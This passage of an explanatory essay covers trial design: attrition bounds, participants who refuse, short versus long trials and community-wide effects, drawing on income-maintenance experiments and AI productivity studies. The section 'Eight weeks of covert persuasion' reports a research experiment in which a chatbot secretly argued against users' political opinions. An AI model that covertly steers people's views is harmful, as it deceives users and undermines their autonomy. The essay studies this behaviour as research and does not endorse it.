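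Riddell and Riddell trace the problem to Seattle, where the groups also differed at the start. In Denver, people who later left the trial had worked about as much beforehand as people who stayed. The official analysis dropped most of those who left, but Riddell and Riddell included them. They estimated that the payments reduced Denver wives' work by 101 hours a year, compared with 103 in the official report. For husbands, they estimated a reduction of 173 hours, compared with 150. The comparison is rough because the official figures cover the second year of the trial and the new ones cover all years, but it suggests that attrition did little to distort the Denver results.

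### Attrition in recent cash pilots

American cities and charities have since run a new wave of pilots, most of them during or after the Covid-19 pandemic, that pay a fixed monthly sum that does not shrink as the recipient earns more. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 of them between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised trials that had published results on employment. They could calculate attrition for 26 of these trials, which lost an average of 37 percent of their participants and 67 percent in the worst case.

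Two of the largest trials had very different dropout rates. Los Angeles paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, relied entirely on surveys to track outcomes, and lost 55 percent of its original sample. The OpenResearch study paid 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas the same monthly sum for three years and had little or no attrition. It combined detailed surveys with administrative records, which governments and other bodies had collected for their own purposes. Its recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group.

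Across all 30 trials, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. These four trials had 55 percent of all recipients, but the average across all 30 gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202.

Attrition does not readily explain the difference, because the Los Angeles trial is one of the four. The small trials are also very imprecise. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In a trial with 150 people in each group, where about half have jobs and 37 percent drop out, the standard error of the employment effect is about 7 percentage points. The published effects ranged from −18.9 to +20.0 points. Their average of +0.8 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

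The OpenResearch trial is better evidence than either average because it was large and kept track of nearly all its participants. But Corinth and Mayhew warn that even the best pilots ran during or soon after the pandemic, and may not show what a permanent national programme would do.

### How far could the missing people change the answer?

When researchers do not know why people left, they can calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing answers would allow, which economists call bounds. Suppose a trial of cash payments assigns 1,000 people to each group and asks them at the end whether they have a job.

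| | Treatment group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered the final survey | 800 (80%) | 650 (65%) |
| Had a job, among those who answered | 560 (70%) | 481 (74%) |
| Did not answer | 200 | 350 |

Comparing only the people who answered gives an effect on employment of −4 percentage points. Worst-case bounds make no assumption about whether the missing people have jobs. For the lower bound, the researchers suppose that all 200 missing people in the treatment group are jobless and all 350 missing people in the control group have jobs. Employment is then 56.0 percent in the treatment group and 83.1 percent in the control group, an effect of −27.1 points. For the upper bound, they reverse both suppositions, which gives 76.0 and 48.1 percent, an effect of +27.9 points.

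For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between the worst-case bounds is the sum of the two groups' missing shares, here 20 + 35 = 55 percentage points. The Los Angeles experiment lost 55 percent of its participants overall. If both groups lost that share, the bounds would be 110 points apart.

The economist David Lee published a method in 2009 that gives narrower bounds in exchange for an assumption. Lee assumes that the treatment affects whether people answer in one direction only. In this example, anyone who would answer as a member of the control group would also answer as a member of the treatment group. The calculation then has three steps:

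1. Random assignment implies that about 65 percent of the treatment group would have answered in either group. That is 650 of the 800 who did answer. The other 150 answered only because they were in the treatment group.
2. Nobody knows who the 150 are. For the upper bound, the researchers assume that all of them are jobless and remove them. Employment among the remaining 650 is 560/650, or 86.2 percent, which is 12.2 points above the control group.
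3. For the lower bound, they assume that all 150 have jobs. Employment among the remaining 650 is 410/650, or 63.1 percent, which is 10.9 points below the control group.

The Lee bounds therefore run from −10.9 to +12.2 points, so the researchers in this example cannot tell whether the payments raised or lowered employment. The bounds apply only to people who would answer whichever group they were in, and a full analysis would widen them to allow for chance.

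Lee's assumption is plausible when payments give people a reason to stay in touch. It fails if the payments also lead some people to drop out, for instance because they use the money to move to another city. The method also depends heavily on the assumption when both groups lose the same share of people, because nobody is then removed and the upper and lower bounds both equal the simple comparison between the groups. A trial that lost 55 percent of each group would have Lee bounds of zero width, even though it had no outcome data for more than half its participants.

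### People who refuse to take part

Bounds deal with people who drop out after assignment. Hausman and Wise treat refusal to join as a separate problem, and illustrate it with the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine. In some areas, researchers randomly gave either the vaccine or a placebo to children whose parents had agreed to an injection. The polio rate per 100,000 was 41 among vaccinated children, 81 among those given the placebo, and 54 among children whose parents had refused.

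The comparison between 41 and 81 is sound for the children who took part, and shows that the vaccine prevented 40 cases per 100,000 among them. But these children had been at higher risk than those whose parents refused. If the vaccine also halved the risk for the children whose parents refused, it would prevent only about 27 cases per 100,000 among them. The trial's result therefore overstates how many cases vaccinating every child would prevent.

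In AI trials, refusal can make the measured benefit too small, because the people who expect to gain most from AI are the least willing to risk working without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in the trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial involved 57 experienced developers of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). Ten of them had taken part in METR's earlier trial, which found that AI made tasks take 19 percent longer.

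METR randomised tasks within the developers' own projects. Developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, and recorded how long the task took. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks. It paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the earlier trial.

For the ten returning developers, AI changed the time per task by −18 percent, with a confidence interval from −38 to +9 percent. For the 47 new developers, the change was −4 percent, with an interval from −15 to +9 percent. Both intervals include zero. METR concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity, for reasons that would not have disappeared with a larger sample:

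| Problem | When it arose | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI | Before assignment | Too small |
| 30 to 50 percent of developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Before assignment | Too small |
| Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI | After assignment | Too small, if the unfinished tasks were the slow ones |
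| Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and could not say how long each task had taken | During measurement | Could go either way |
| Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, such as more tests or documentation | During the task | Could go either way |

One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 50 percent on the other four. AI would save 26 percent of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the first six tasks, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 10 percent.

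Neither the Lee bounds nor the worst-case bounds can correct for the withheld tasks, which are missing from both sides because the developer removed them before METR randomly assigned the tasks. If every submitted task had a complete record, both sets of bounds would shrink to a single figure of 10 percent, which would be correct for those tasks but wrong for the developer's work as a whole. Bounds could help with tasks that developers abandoned after learning that they could not use AI, since METR knows which tasks those were. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

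METR thinks the true time saving is probably at least as large as it estimated, and that refusal affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It attributes the increase in refusal mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but says the pay cut probably contributed. The trial cannot separate these causes because the tools improved and pay fell at the same time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's data to explore how large the bias might be. AI saved 6 percent of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted, before assignment, that it would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25 percent.

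TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the overall saving to about 20 percent. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large figure, and presents the result as a rough guide, not a correction. The calculation also cannot go far beyond the gains seen on tasks that developers were willing to submit, whereas the saving on a task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it is 90 percent.

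### Keeping people in the trial

After the August trial, METR listed several alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay more, or give every developer the same fixed task. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each used AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make joining even less attractive to anyone who relies on AI. METR also ran a survey in May 2026, a method it calls flawed but useful alongside other evidence.

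METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot with a different design, in which everyone used AI. Participants received either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

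Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold a task. The design therefore measures only the advantage of one model over another on a single task, not how either compares with working unaided. Researchers could combine the results of a series of such trials. If one model is 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor and the next is 1.5 times as fast again, the combined gain is 2.7 times, provided that the tasks are comparable. But the series would still not compare the oldest model with no AI.

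An employer whose staff already use chatbots may not need that link. A trial can offer a random half of the staff something extra, such as training, a better model or a higher usage limit. The control group loses nothing, so its members have little reason to refuse. The trial will need more participants than one that compares AI with no AI, because the effect of the extra help is likely to be smaller.

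Researchers can offer delayed access, promising the control group the tool when the trial ends, as Alibaba did for its customer service agents. This makes people more willing to accept a place in the control group if they cannot yet get the tool elsewhere, but it offers nothing to a developer who already uses AI every day. It also ends the comparison when the control group gets the tool, before slow changes in skills or careers have appeared. Some people may postpone work that the tool would help with until they have it.

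Paying the control group can reduce both attrition and refusal. This is easier to justify in an AI trial than in a cash trial, where money is the treatment. If recipients get $1,000 a month and the control group gets $50 for staying in touch, the trial measures the effect of an extra $950. In an AI trial, paying the control group does not change its access to AI.

But persuading people to give up AI may be expensive. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks could have earned $1,000 for doing one by hand, or $100 for doing it with AI in 2 hours, and still preferred not to risk having to do it by hand. Higher pay is more practical for an experiment lasting a few days than for one lasting a year.

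The best protection against attrition after assignment is an outcome that researchers can observe without the participant's help. A payroll file shows whether people still have jobs even if they ignore every survey. Researchers should ask for permission to use such records when people enrol, and make clear that the permission will continue if they stop answering surveys. OpenResearch kept attrition close to zero in a three-year trial this way. Records cannot replace surveys for outcomes such as trust or loneliness, which nobody records routinely.

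Existing records can also support studies that ask nobody to give up AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of software work, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that the tools raised coding productivity but output and employment did not rise to match. With AI agents, the extra code created a bottleneck, because colleagues took longer to review it and asked for more revisions. This design avoids refusal but lacks random assignment, because the firms chose when to adopt, and early adopters may differ from firms that waited.

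When an outcome can only be measured by survey, researchers can reserve part of the budget for tracking down a random sample of the people who did not answer. In the invented employment trial, they might randomly choose 70 of the 350 missing people in the control group and 40 of the 200 in the treatment group, and keep making visits until they had found them all. Each person found stands for five missing people. If 42 of the 70 and 30 of the 40 have jobs, the estimated employment rates are 69.1 percent in the control group and 71.0 percent in the treatment group. The estimated effect changes from −4 points to about +2, with no assumption about why people stopped answering. Finding all 110 people would be expensive, and any who remained missing would bring back some of the uncertainty.

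## Trials of different lengths: temporary and permanent effects

Even a trial that keeps all its participants can give a poor forecast of a permanent policy. Families in the income experiments knew that their payments would stop, usually after three years, which gave them reasons to behave differently from people who expect payments to continue. While the New Jersey trial was still running, Metcalf (1971) worked out in *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments* that a temporary trial makes the income effect of the guarantee look too small and the substitution effect of the reduction rate look too large.

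### Why three years of payments have a weak income effect

In Metcalf's model, people plan their work and spending over the rest of their lives, and can save or borrow at a fixed rate of interest. Suppose a family will receive $1,000 a year for three years, and interest is 5 percent after inflation. Today the payments are worth

$1,000/1.05 + $1,000/1.05² + $1,000/1.05³ = $2,723

A family with $2,723 in the bank could draw about $136 a year in interest forever. A family that plans this far ahead will therefore treat the three-year payment like a permanent rise in income of about $136 a year. A permanent payment of $1,000 a year would have an income effect about seven times as large.

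More generally, a trial of T years captures this share of the income effect of a permanent programme:

share = [1 − (1 + i)<sup>−T</sup>] / [1 − (1 + i)<sup>−H</sup>]

Here i is the annual interest rate and H is the number of years the family plans ahead. For a three-year trial, the shares are as follows.

| Interest rate | Family plans 6 years ahead | 30 years ahead | Without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
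| 5% | 54% | 18% | 14% |
| 10% | 57% | 26% | 25% |
| 20% | 63% | 42% | 42% |

Poor families often pay high interest on their debts, so the lower rows may describe them better. A family that can neither save nor borrow spends each payment as it arrives, so it would respond to a three-year guarantee as strongly as to a permanent one.

Metcalf and Cain (1972), in *Interpreting the Results of Short-Duration Income-Maintenance Experiments*, suggested inferring how families saw the payments from what they did with them. In the 5 percent example, a family that plans over an unlimited future and knows the payments are temporary will save about $864 of the first $1,000. But saving is hard to measure. If a family buys a refrigerator, part of the purchase is saving, because the family will still be using it after the payments stop.

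Metcalf and Cain also suggested giving families plans of different lengths and comparing the results. The families would have to know the length from the start. Extending a three-year plan at the end of the third year would not work, because the family would already have made its decisions expecting the money to stop then.

### Why a temporary reduction rate has a strong effect

During a three-year trial with a 50 percent reduction rate, an hour off costs a worker on $3 an hour only $1.50. When the trial ends, the cost goes back to $3. Anyone who hopes to spend a few months repairing a house, studying or looking after a baby at some point in the next ten years therefore has a financial reason to do it during the trial. Burtless calls this a "sale on leisure". Under a permanent programme, an hour off would still cost $1.50 in later years, so people would have no such reason to take the time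 off sooner.

Metcalf derived a rough formula for the size of the exaggeration, which holds if tastes and wages stay the same over time:

exaggeration = s × (extra spending on time off / extra spending on goods)

Here *s* is the share of each extra dollar that families save during the trial. At an interest rate of 10 percent, families that look far ahead will save about 75 cents of each extra dollar. If they divide the other 25 cents between time off and goods in the ratio one to three, the trial will exaggerate the substitution effect by 0.75 × 1/3, or 25 percent.

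The net error depends on the plan. The table below applies these figures to two invented plans. In both, the trial shows 25 percent of the income effect and 125 percent of the substitution effect. Each sum lists the income effect first.

| Plan | Yearly fall in hours, permanent programme | Yearly fall in hours, three-year trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous guarantee, low reduction rate | 100 + 60 = 160 | 25 + 75 = 100 |
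| Small guarantee, high reduction rate | 20 + 100 = 120 | 5 + 125 = 130 |

The trial understates the response to the generous plan by 38 percent and overstates the response to the other plan by 8 percent. As a result, the generous plan appears to reduce work less, although it would reduce work more in the long run. A government that wanted to protect work and relied on the trial would therefore choose the wrong plan. Researchers can correct the error only if they have estimated the two effects separately, which is another reason to test many combinations of guarantee and rate.

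Metcalf named three assumptions that might not hold. Families in the model know exactly how long the payments will last, but real families may have expected the government to adopt a similar scheme before the trial ended. Families in the model can also borrow freely and change their working hours at once, but the Seattle-Denver results suggest that real families took years to change theirs.

### Three, five and twenty years in Seattle and Denver

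Seattle-Denver was the only American trial that offered plans of different lengths. Burtless summarises the comparison that Philip Robins and Richard West published in 1980.

| | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in hours, three-year group, mid-trial | 7% | 14% | 13% |
| Largest fall in hours, five-year group | 13% (years 3 and 4) | 27% (years 4 and 5) | 32% (year 5) |
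| Time to reach 90% of the full response | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |

The five-year families may have cut their hours more because they had more time to react, or because the experimenters had promised them more money. Robins and West therefore also compared the groups at the same time after enrolment, such as two years. Husbands and wives in the five-year group still cut their hours substantially more, but single mothers did not.

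If people make the same fraction of their remaining adjustment each year, the times in the table imply that a one-year trial would capture 62 percent of the full response among husbands, 47 percent among wives and 40 percent among single mothers. A slow response makes sense because most of the fall in hours came from people spending longer between jobs, and only some people leave a job in any given year.

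In a 1982 analysis of the same data, Burtless and David Greenberg found signs of the sale on leisure. People on three-year plans, particularly women, responded more strongly to the reduction rate than people on five-year plans. On plans with a small guarantee and a high reduction rate, three-year families might therefore have cut their hours more than five-year families.

The reported gap between the groups is larger than Metcalf's model can explain. Five years of payments are worth at most 1.67 times as much as three years, and less if there is any interest. The substitution effect should be no stronger in the longer plan. The total response should therefore grow by less than two-thirds, but Robins and West's figures for husbands nearly double, from 7 to 13 percent. Slow adjustment could explain part of the gap, because the 13 percent figure comes from a later year.

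Stephens (2007), in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences in the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance*, found another explanation. Seattle-Denver also contained a job-training experiment, which enrolled about 60 percent of households, including some in the control group. The original analysts made strong assumptions about how people responded to the training so that their estimates would be more precise, but such assumptions can produce misleading results. For example, if training takes people away from work and families with five years of payments choose longer courses, an analyst who assumes that training affects everyone equally will attribute the extra lost hours of work to the length of the payments.

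When Stephens relaxed the assumptions, the gap between men in the three-year and five-year groups shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The gap for women almost disappeared. Unlike the original results, the new ones mostly agree with the standard economic model of lifetime planning. The estimates of 2.4, 3.6 and 4.5 years come from the same 1980 analysis as the original gap, so they also deserve caution.

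Stephens's result does not show how families would respond to a permanent programme. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 a year for five years is equivalent to $216 a year for ever, and $1,000 a year for three years is equivalent to $136. Both amounts are far below the $1,000 a year that a permanent programme would provide, so comparing the three-year and five-year plans is a weak test of the effect of permanence.

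The 20-year group would have been a much better test, because 20 years of payments are equivalent to $623 a year forever. But it contained only about 190 families. The payments also stopped well before the 20 years were up, so the experiment never measured how people behave over two decades of guaranteed income.

### Two years and twelve years in Kenya

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes the early results of a later trial in rural Kenya that varied the promised length of the payments. The charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years, and adults in 80 other villages the same amount for two years. In another 71 villages it paid adults about $500 in a lump sum, roughly the value of the two-year payments. Another 100 villages received nothing.

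Banerjee and colleagues compared the villages after about two years. By then, people with the 12-year promise had received about as much money as people with the two-year promise, so the main difference between them was what they expected to receive later. Businesses and business income grew more in the 12-year villages than in the two-year villages, and also grew strongly in the lump-sum villages. The researchers detected no fall in total work in any group, but people moved from wage work to self-employment.

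It is hard to open a shop or buy a motorcycle taxi with a small monthly payment. People promised 12 years of payments could afford to put money aside, and many used savings clubs in which members take turns receiving the whole pot. People promised only two years had less reason to make that commitment. Researchers testing only the two-year plan would have underestimated how much business a lasting income can create.

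The Kenyan families were much poorer than those in Seattle and had few formal jobs to give up, so the trial cannot settle how much Americans would work. But it shows that researchers can detect the effect of a 12-year promise long before the 12 years are over.

### What a short AI trial can miss or exaggerate

The effects of an AI tool may change over time for at least four reasons. The novelty wears off, people learn to use the tool better, they may lose the ability to work without it, and employers may reorganise work or hire different people. A short trial exaggerates the effect of novelty and tends to miss the other three changes.

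People often try harder with something new, and they also know when their access will end. Before a three-month licence expires, an employee has a reason to clear a backlog of jobs that AI does well, much as families had a reason to take time off before the payments stopped.

Learning has the opposite effect. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, notes that users take years to learn what a new tool can do. Novelty and learning can also offset each other. Suppose novelty raises output by 10 percent in the first month and has worn off by the sixth, while learning adds nothing in the first month and 10 percent by the sixth. The measured effect is 10 percent in both months, and a researcher might conclude that nothing had changed.

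Model upgrades during a trial also make it harder to measure the effect of experience. Researchers can separate the two by randomising the date on which each person starts. In June, for example, some people would have used the tool for six months and others for two weeks, but all would be using the same version.

Employers' decisions take longer, and a temporary trial may never prompt them. Suppose that reorganising an office around an AI tool costs $50,000 and saves $20,000 a year. The office would need to keep the tool for two and a half years just to recover the cost, so a sensible manager in a one-year trial will leave the office as it is. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that tasks AI does not speed up, such as meetings and code reviews, will hold back productivity until firms restructure and train their staff.

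A six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant fits this account. According to a summary in the index Empirical Economics of AI, Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues (2025) randomised access among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Workers with Copilot spent about two hours a week less on email, but the researchers could not detect any change in the mix of their tasks. Six months may have been too short for the mix to change. One person also can't easily rearrange a job when many colleagues don't have the tool.

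Staffing may change slowly even when everyone expects AI to stay. Wallsten examined the acknowledgements of 11,718 economics working papers and found that the share thanking a research assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after it. The study is not an experiment, and acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of employment. But even if AI caused the whole fall, the fall was three percentage points in almost four years. A trial lasting a few months would have little chance of detecting a change of that size.

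### Trials that take the tool away

In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared that relying on AI would make them lose their skills. Researchers can test for this loss by giving people an AI tool, taking it away and seeing how well they work without it.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave data science problems to management consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. The treatment group had ChatGPT, and the control group had public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Both groups had 20 minutes of training in using their tools. Each consultant was assigned two of three 90-minute tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding,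 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

Both groups then answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the treatment group did better. The control group had also practised on the same tasks, so this result does not show that ChatGPT harmed the treatment group. The two groups seem to have learned about the same amount, whether that was a little or a lot. Attrition makes the comparison less certain, since only 487 of the 986 consultants who took part submitted work. The treatment group was also worse than the control group afterwards at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

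Cruces and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,174 adults in Argentina, described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from an imaginary boss. The whole experiment took them 21 minutes on average. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation takes an average person past about a third of the others.)

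Participants then explained the cause of the problem and answered questions about it without AI. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and more educated people scored about the same either way. The questions tested understanding and memory of the one problem participants had just worked on, and Cruces and colleagues do not regard the follow-up as a general test of skill. People who had used AI heavily did well on it only if they had also put sustained effort into the task, but they chose how hard to work, so those who made the effort may simply have been more capable.

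When people use AI during a task may also matter. A trial at the University of Minnesota, described by Midwest Frontier AI, randomly assigned about 100 law students to use AI either from the outset or only as a final editor. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the students who used AI from the outset did better later, even without it. The trial compared two ways of using AI, so it cannot show whether either is better for learning than not using AI.

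A test straight after a task cannot detect the loss of an older skill, which would probably take months of disuse. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, looked for changes over three months. A Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the design in detail:

1. Eleven American law firms put forward patent lawyers, and 133 of them entered the trial. Within each firm, the researchers sorted the lawyers by experience and randomly gave about two-thirds of them, 90 in all, an AI writing tool made by Google. The other 43 had no such tool until the trial was over.
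2. After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an invented product. The treatment group could use the tool.
3. After about 90 days, all the lawyers also corrected a patent draft full of errors, without AI.
4. Patent lawyers from another firm marked the work without knowing who had used AI.

With the tool, lawyers scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the first draft and 0.38 higher on the second. These similar figures are only weak evidence that experience made little difference, because the second task was harder and Google had updated the tool in the meantime.

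In the correction task, lawyers with at least seven years' experience scored 0.45 standard deviations higher if they had spent the three months with AI. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that they had more strong results and more weak ones. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Autor's conclusion that AI evens out performance but widens differences in skill.

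The trial included too few juniors to support much confidence in their result. Of the 91 lawyers who completed the correction task, 24 were juniors, and only seven of those were in the control group. A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so AI could have raised or lowered the juniors' scores by 0.8 standard deviations without the trial detecting it. By the same rough calculation, the standard error for the seniors is about 0.26, and the trial cannot establish that seniors gained more than juniors. Adjusting for other differences between the lawyers could reduce these standard errors somewhat.

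The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, which would have helped. Lichtenberg also reports that Google ran and paid for the study, that six of the seven authors work there, and that the law firms draft patents for Google. Blind marking limits how much these ties could have influenced the scores.

All these lawyers had learned their profession before the trial began, most of them without AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* raises a separate concern that AI could remove the conditions in which a whole generation builds expertise. Researchers would have to follow beginners for years to test that.

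### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Longer treatments do not always have stronger effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Some spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Others had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, and a control group did neither.

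The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.069. That is about 1 percentage point of opinion, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On an index of three survey questions, the open conversation's effect was closer to ten times as large.

The comparison does not show that a short treatment works better than a long one, because the groups differed in more than duration. Only one chatbot hid its purpose, and it may also have presented far less argument in total because it had to wait for the subject to arise. To estimate this covert chatbot's effect, Velez and colleagues counted the people assigned to the open conversation as controls, which suggests that the open conversation took place at the end of the eight weeks. If so, they measured its effect soon afterward, and some of that effect may have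 faded later.

A trial with four treatment groups would separate these explanations: covert persuasion once, covert persuasion for eight weeks, open persuasion once, and open persuasion for eight weeks. Comparing the two open groups at the same date would show the effect of duration with the method held constant. Velez and colleagues found no clear evidence that the covert effect grew over the eight weeks.

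### Would a long AI trial only test obsolete tools?

A five-year trial could measure learning, loss of skill and changes in hiring much better than a three-month one, but the tools would probably be out of date before the results appeared. For example, a trial that ran from December 2021 to December 2026 would have begun almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

Short trials have the same problem to a lesser degree. Google never made its patent-drafting tool a separate product, and had moved the tool's features into other software by the time the results came out. The consultants used GPT-4 and the Argentine participants used GPT-4.1, and newer models have long since overtaken both. For an experiment that takes an afternoon, nearly all the delay comes from analysis and publication.

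Obsolete software matters more for some outcomes than for others. The time a lawyer saved on drafts in 2025 is a poor guide to the time AI will save in 2030. For time savings and quality, a new short trial for each generation of models is cheaper and more informative than one long trial. If lawyers lost judgement after five years of letting software write their first drafts, the loss would depend less on which software they used, as long as it did the same part of the job throughout. That finding would lose much of its value if AI came to check the drafts as well.

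To study slower effects, researchers could randomise how long the tool will be available, as GiveDirectly did with cash. A company might promise some branches an AI tool for one year and others the same tool for five, then compare them after 12 months. Both groups would have used the same models for the same time, so any difference in hiring or training would come from the promise. To follow Metcalf and Cain's advice, the company would have to announce the length at the start. It would also need to set the money aside, because managers who doubt the promise will behave as if the tool were temporary.

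Varying the length of the licence works better for branches than for individual employees. Most employees expect to have some kind of AI in five years whatever happens to the trial, so a longer licence gives them little reason to change their plans. A branch manager deciding whether to take on two apprentices has more reason to care whether the branch will still have the tool, and the budget for it, when they finish their training.

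Another option is to run a large short trial and keep a small part of it going. Suppose researchers follow 200 people with the tool and 200 without it for five years, and about half of each group leave their original occupation. The standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 14 points. Payroll files would make it cheaper to follow people, much as administrative records allowed researchers to trace the Seattle-Denver families after 40 years. But many people in the control group would start using AI on their own.

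Researchers can also define the treatment as lasting access to AI, with the employer committed to replacing the tool as better ones appear. The trial would then measure the effect of giving staff current AI tools for five years, but it could not show which model had caused a change. This limitation would matter to a software buyer choosing between two products, but much less to a law firm deciding whether its trainees should use AI from their first day.

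## Whole-community trials and effects on people outside the treatment group

A longer trial gives people more time to respond, but if it treats only a few people, it still misses the changes in wages, prices, vacancies or norms that appear when a programme reaches many people at once. Economists call these general equilibrium effects. To measure them, researchers have treated everyone in a town, or treated different shares of people in different places.

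### When there are too few jobs

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a town with 500 vacancies. Researchers give a random half of them an AI tool that writes job applications. Of the 500 people with the tool, 300 find work (60 percent), compared with 200 of the 500 without it (40 percent). The researchers report that the tool raises employment by 20 percentage points.

Yet 500 people would find work whether everybody had the tool or nobody did. Half of the reported 20-point gain is a real benefit to users, whose chances of finding work rose from 50 to 60 percent. The other half is a loss to the control group, whose chances fell from 50 to 40 percent.

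The table shows what happens as more people get the tool, assuming a user is always one and a half times as likely as a non-user to find work.

| People with the tool | Users who find work | Others who find work | Gap between the groups | All job seekers who find work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 50.0% | – | 50% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 47.6% | 23.8 points | 50% |
| 500 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points | 50% |
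| 900 | 51.7% | 34.5% | 17.2 points | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | – | – | 50% |

A trial with only a few users would hardly harm the control group, and would correctly estimate what the tool does for one more user. That estimate would help a job seeker decide whether to pay for the tool, but it would badly mislead a government thinking of giving the tool to everyone.

The number of vacancies might also change. If better applications helped employers choose candidates and led them to create 50 extra jobs, giving everyone access would raise employment from 50 to 55 percent. A trial inside the town cannot distinguish new jobs from jobs that users took from the control group.

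### Direct, spillover and total effects

Let s be the share of people in a place who get the offer of a treatment. Y(1, s) is the average outcome of those who get the offer, and Y(0, s) is the average outcome of their neighbours who do not. Y(0, 0) is the average outcome in a place where nobody gets it. Then:

direct effect = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

spillover effect = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

total effect = spillover effect + s × direct effect

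The total effect is the change in the average for the whole place. In the invented town, the direct effect is 20 points and the spillover effect is −10 points, so the total effect is −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0.

An ordinary trial measures only the direct effect. To measure the spillover, researchers need places where nobody gets the treatment. To measure the effect of a universal programme, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), they also need places where everybody gets it.

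Calnitsky and Latner describe several changes that the American income experiments could not have detected. If many workers cut their hours, employers might raise wages to win them back. People with too much work might give up hours that people with too little would gladly take. For example, if two people who each work 40 hours cut back to 30, a third who had no job could work 20, and total hours would stay the same. Workers with a guaranteed income could also hold out longer for better pay, and leaving a job is easier when friends have done the same.

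Some of these changes would reduce work and others would increase it, so theory alone cannot show whether the American figures of 7 and 17 percent are too high or too low. The American trials enrolled mainly poor families, so they also could not show whether better-off people would cut their hours enough to qualify for payments, as anyone in Dauphin could do.

### Work in Dauphin

Mincome offered payments to every family in Dauphin and the surrounding rural municipality, but most people never received any money. Staff knocked on every door, and families could apply by post then or later. At least 706 households, with about 2,128 members, received payments at some point, or 18 to 20 percent of the population. Forget gives a higher figure, about a third, for the share of families who qualified at any one time, and adds that many would have received very little.

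Mincome also enrolled scattered families in other small Manitoba towns in the same plan, and followed a control group there that received nothing. Calnitsky and Latner used these two groups to split the effect on work into an individual part and a community part. They counted a household as taking part in the labour market in any month when it earned wages.

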